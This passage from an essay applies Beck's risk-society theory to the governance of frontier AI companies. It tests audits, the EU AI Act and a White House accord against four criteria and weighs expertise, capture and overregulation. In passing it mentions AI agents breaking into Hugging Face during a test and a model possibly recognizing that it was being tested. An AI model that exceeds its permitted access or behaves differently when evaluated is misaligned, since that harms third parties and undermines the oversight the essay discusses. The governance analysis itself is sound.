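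Cohen and Suzor would therefore add ways for people to contest a company's decisions from outside. People would need to be able to organize and to get information that does not come from the company, and no single body should hold all the power over a system. This resembles Beck's differential politics, with more attention to who has the means to take part. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that the appearance of democracy can obstruct actual democracy. People have called Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, its "supreme court". Such language makes it easier to argue that public control would only duplicate what already exists.

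### Four tests

Beck's theory suggests four questions about any arrangement for controlling AI:

- Does the developer have to show that its model is acceptably safe, or does somebody else have to show that it is dangerous?
- Is the tester independent of the developer?
- Can the people who might be harmed stop a project, either directly or through someone they have authorized?
- Is the company bound by the result?

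The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September come close to Beck's idea of informed critics inside an organization, and they could notice things that tests of a finished model would miss. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can ask them to leave, and they have no power to stop a training run. A law of the kind Amodei now wants could prevent companies from removing the evaluators, but it wouldn't necessarily let them stop a training run.

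The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can restrict the model or remove it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need approval before releasing a model, so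 the Commission may have to find faults in a model that people are already using.

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of AI developers. A legal requirement is an improvement on the White House accord, but an audit's value depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework may give a clean report to a company with a weak framework.

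| Arrangement | Must the developer show safety? | Is the tester independent? | Can those affected stop a project? | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | Partly; the company lets them in | No | No |
| White House accord | No | Partly; an outside auditor | No | No |
| European Commission | Partly; no approval before release | Yes, if the Commission runs its own evaluation | Only through the Commission | Yes |
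| Illinois audit law | Partly; audits are compulsory | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | No | The duty to be audited is |
| Anthropic's public constitution | No | No; Anthropic ran the tests | No | No |

The European arrangement does best, largely because it has authorization. Erman and Furendal use the Commission as an example of indirect authorization, since elected governments appoint its members. But the Commission acts for Europeans. A patient in Brazil whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted attack has no influence over it, even though a developer may change a model to meet European requirements and then give that version to all its customers.

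Only a licensing system, in which a developer must satisfy an independent authority before it trains or releases a model, could pass all four tests. Even then, the people affected would usually act through the authority rather than directly. Aviation and medicine already have such systems, so the idea is less radical than it may sound to a software company.

### What people say they want

Polls suggest that most people want outside control of AI companies but do not necessarily want to exercise it themselves. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed Americans in the spring of 2025 and found that 54% thought the government should make rules for companies developing AI, while 53% thought the companies should work together on shared rules. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) Only 16% thought each company should make its own. When Gallup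 asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, the most popular answer. 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

A British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88% of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

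These answers are more consistent with a preference for authorized experts than for a permanent citizens' assembly. But they are only a rough guide, because respondents give up nothing by favoring caution in a poll. They might answer differently if asked about giving up a useful service or letting a Chinese company take the lead. Members of a citizens' assembly, unlike poll respondents, spend days hearing about such trade-offs before they vote.

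### Expertise, speed and capture

Laypeople have often been asked to deliberate about technology, though many people doubt that they know enough to take part. *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?* (Weingart, 2019) describes a movement for participatory technology assessment that has produced consensus conferences, round tables and similar experiments. Between 2016 and 2018, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge studied several questions. On abortion, it heard medical and legal experts and recommended a more liberal law, and 66% of voters then agreed in a referendum to remove the constitutional ban. Members of an assembly on AI could likewise hear from experts and would not need to know how to train a model.

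Public participation doesn't create knowledge that nobody has. Pellizzoni (2003) doubts that new ways of producing and managing knowledge can cope with radical uncertainty, and *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that science and participation together often produce "irreducible discord and confusion". A vote can't settle a technical question, such as whether a model recognized a test. But even if forecasters agreed that the chance of extinction from AI was 1%, their expertise wouldn't tell anyone whether that chance is worth taking for the sake of new medicines. Lay people are as well placed as experts to answer that question, and they can also correct what experts assume about their workplaces.

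AI also develops faster than any assembly can meet. This is a strong objection to voting on each model, but a weaker one to general rules, which an assembly or legislature could make in advance and an agency could apply. The burden of proof also matters. If an agency needs 60 days to review a model and the company may sell it until the agency finds a fault, the public bears the risk for those 60 days. A company that has to wait for approval loses 60 days of sales, which gives it a good reason to supply clear evidence quickly. A review before release would still have come too late to protect Hugging Face, since the agents broke in during a test. Rules to prevent that kind of accident have to cover the conditions in which companies train and test models.

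Companies may also capture whoever is supposed to control them. Erman and Furendal note that in 2023 the head of OpenAI was advising a US Senate subcommittee and meeting European leaders while his company lobbied over the AI Act. Members of an assembly chosen by lot are harder to win over, because nobody knows in advance who they will be and they have no election campaigns to fund. Companies could more easily influence what the members hear. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would have experts with competing views testify, and suggests that assemblies could question them much as lawyers question witnesses in court. For frontier AI, this would require paying for independent specialists, since many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that build them. The risk of capture is a reason to design public control carefully, but hardly a reason to leave the decisions with the companies,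 since that would give them the same power outright.

### Rival states and overregulation

One objection to democratic control is that if a democracy restrains its companies, a rival country's companies may overtake them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons expects national bodies to reach conflicting decisions, and he proposes international forums to pressure governments into compromises, though he accepts that these would probably not be binding. The objection matters more for some measures than for others. An independent audit or a duty to report incidents is unlikely to make a country lose its lead, but a long pause might.

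Voters may also decide that falling behind China is worse than an accident at home, in which case democratic control would speed up the race. Democracies have built nuclear weapons with broad public support. People who favor democratic control because they expect it to slow AI down may therefore be disappointed. Democratic control mainly determines who may accept a danger, not how much danger they will accept. A country that votes to race also endangers people who had no vote.

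The lawyer Lucas Bergkamp attacks the theory more directly in the *Journal of Risk Research*, arguing that risk-society thinking itself leads to overregulation. He has a point, because if the gravest dangers cannot be calculated, nobody can show that a rule has reduced them enough, and there is always an argument for another rule. Beck recognized the drawbacks of bureaucracy, which is one reason he preferred rival experts and independent courts to parliamentary approval. But he offers no way to tell when a society has taken enough precautions.

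After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel appointed Beck to a 17-member ethics commission on energy. The commission, which included scientists, clergy, politicians and business leaders, recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament agreed by a large majority, and the last reactors closed in 2023. The process had much of what Beck had asked for. A broad group discussed a hazardous technology in terms that went beyond engineering, and an elected body made the final decision.

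The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later studied the reactors that closed first. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think that the benefits of closing the reactors were larger. A defender of the decision could reply that their calculation requires a probability for a major accident, which Beck said nobody could supply. But the precaution itself led to deaths from coal smoke, and those deaths could be calculated.

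A body that decides about AI could make the same mistake by counting only the dangers of a new model. If it delays a model that would have helped find a treatment for a disease, some patients will die waiting, and nobody will report their deaths as an AI incident. The burden of proof can reasonably fall on the developer, but whoever judges the proof should also have to publish an estimate of what people would lose from a refusal.
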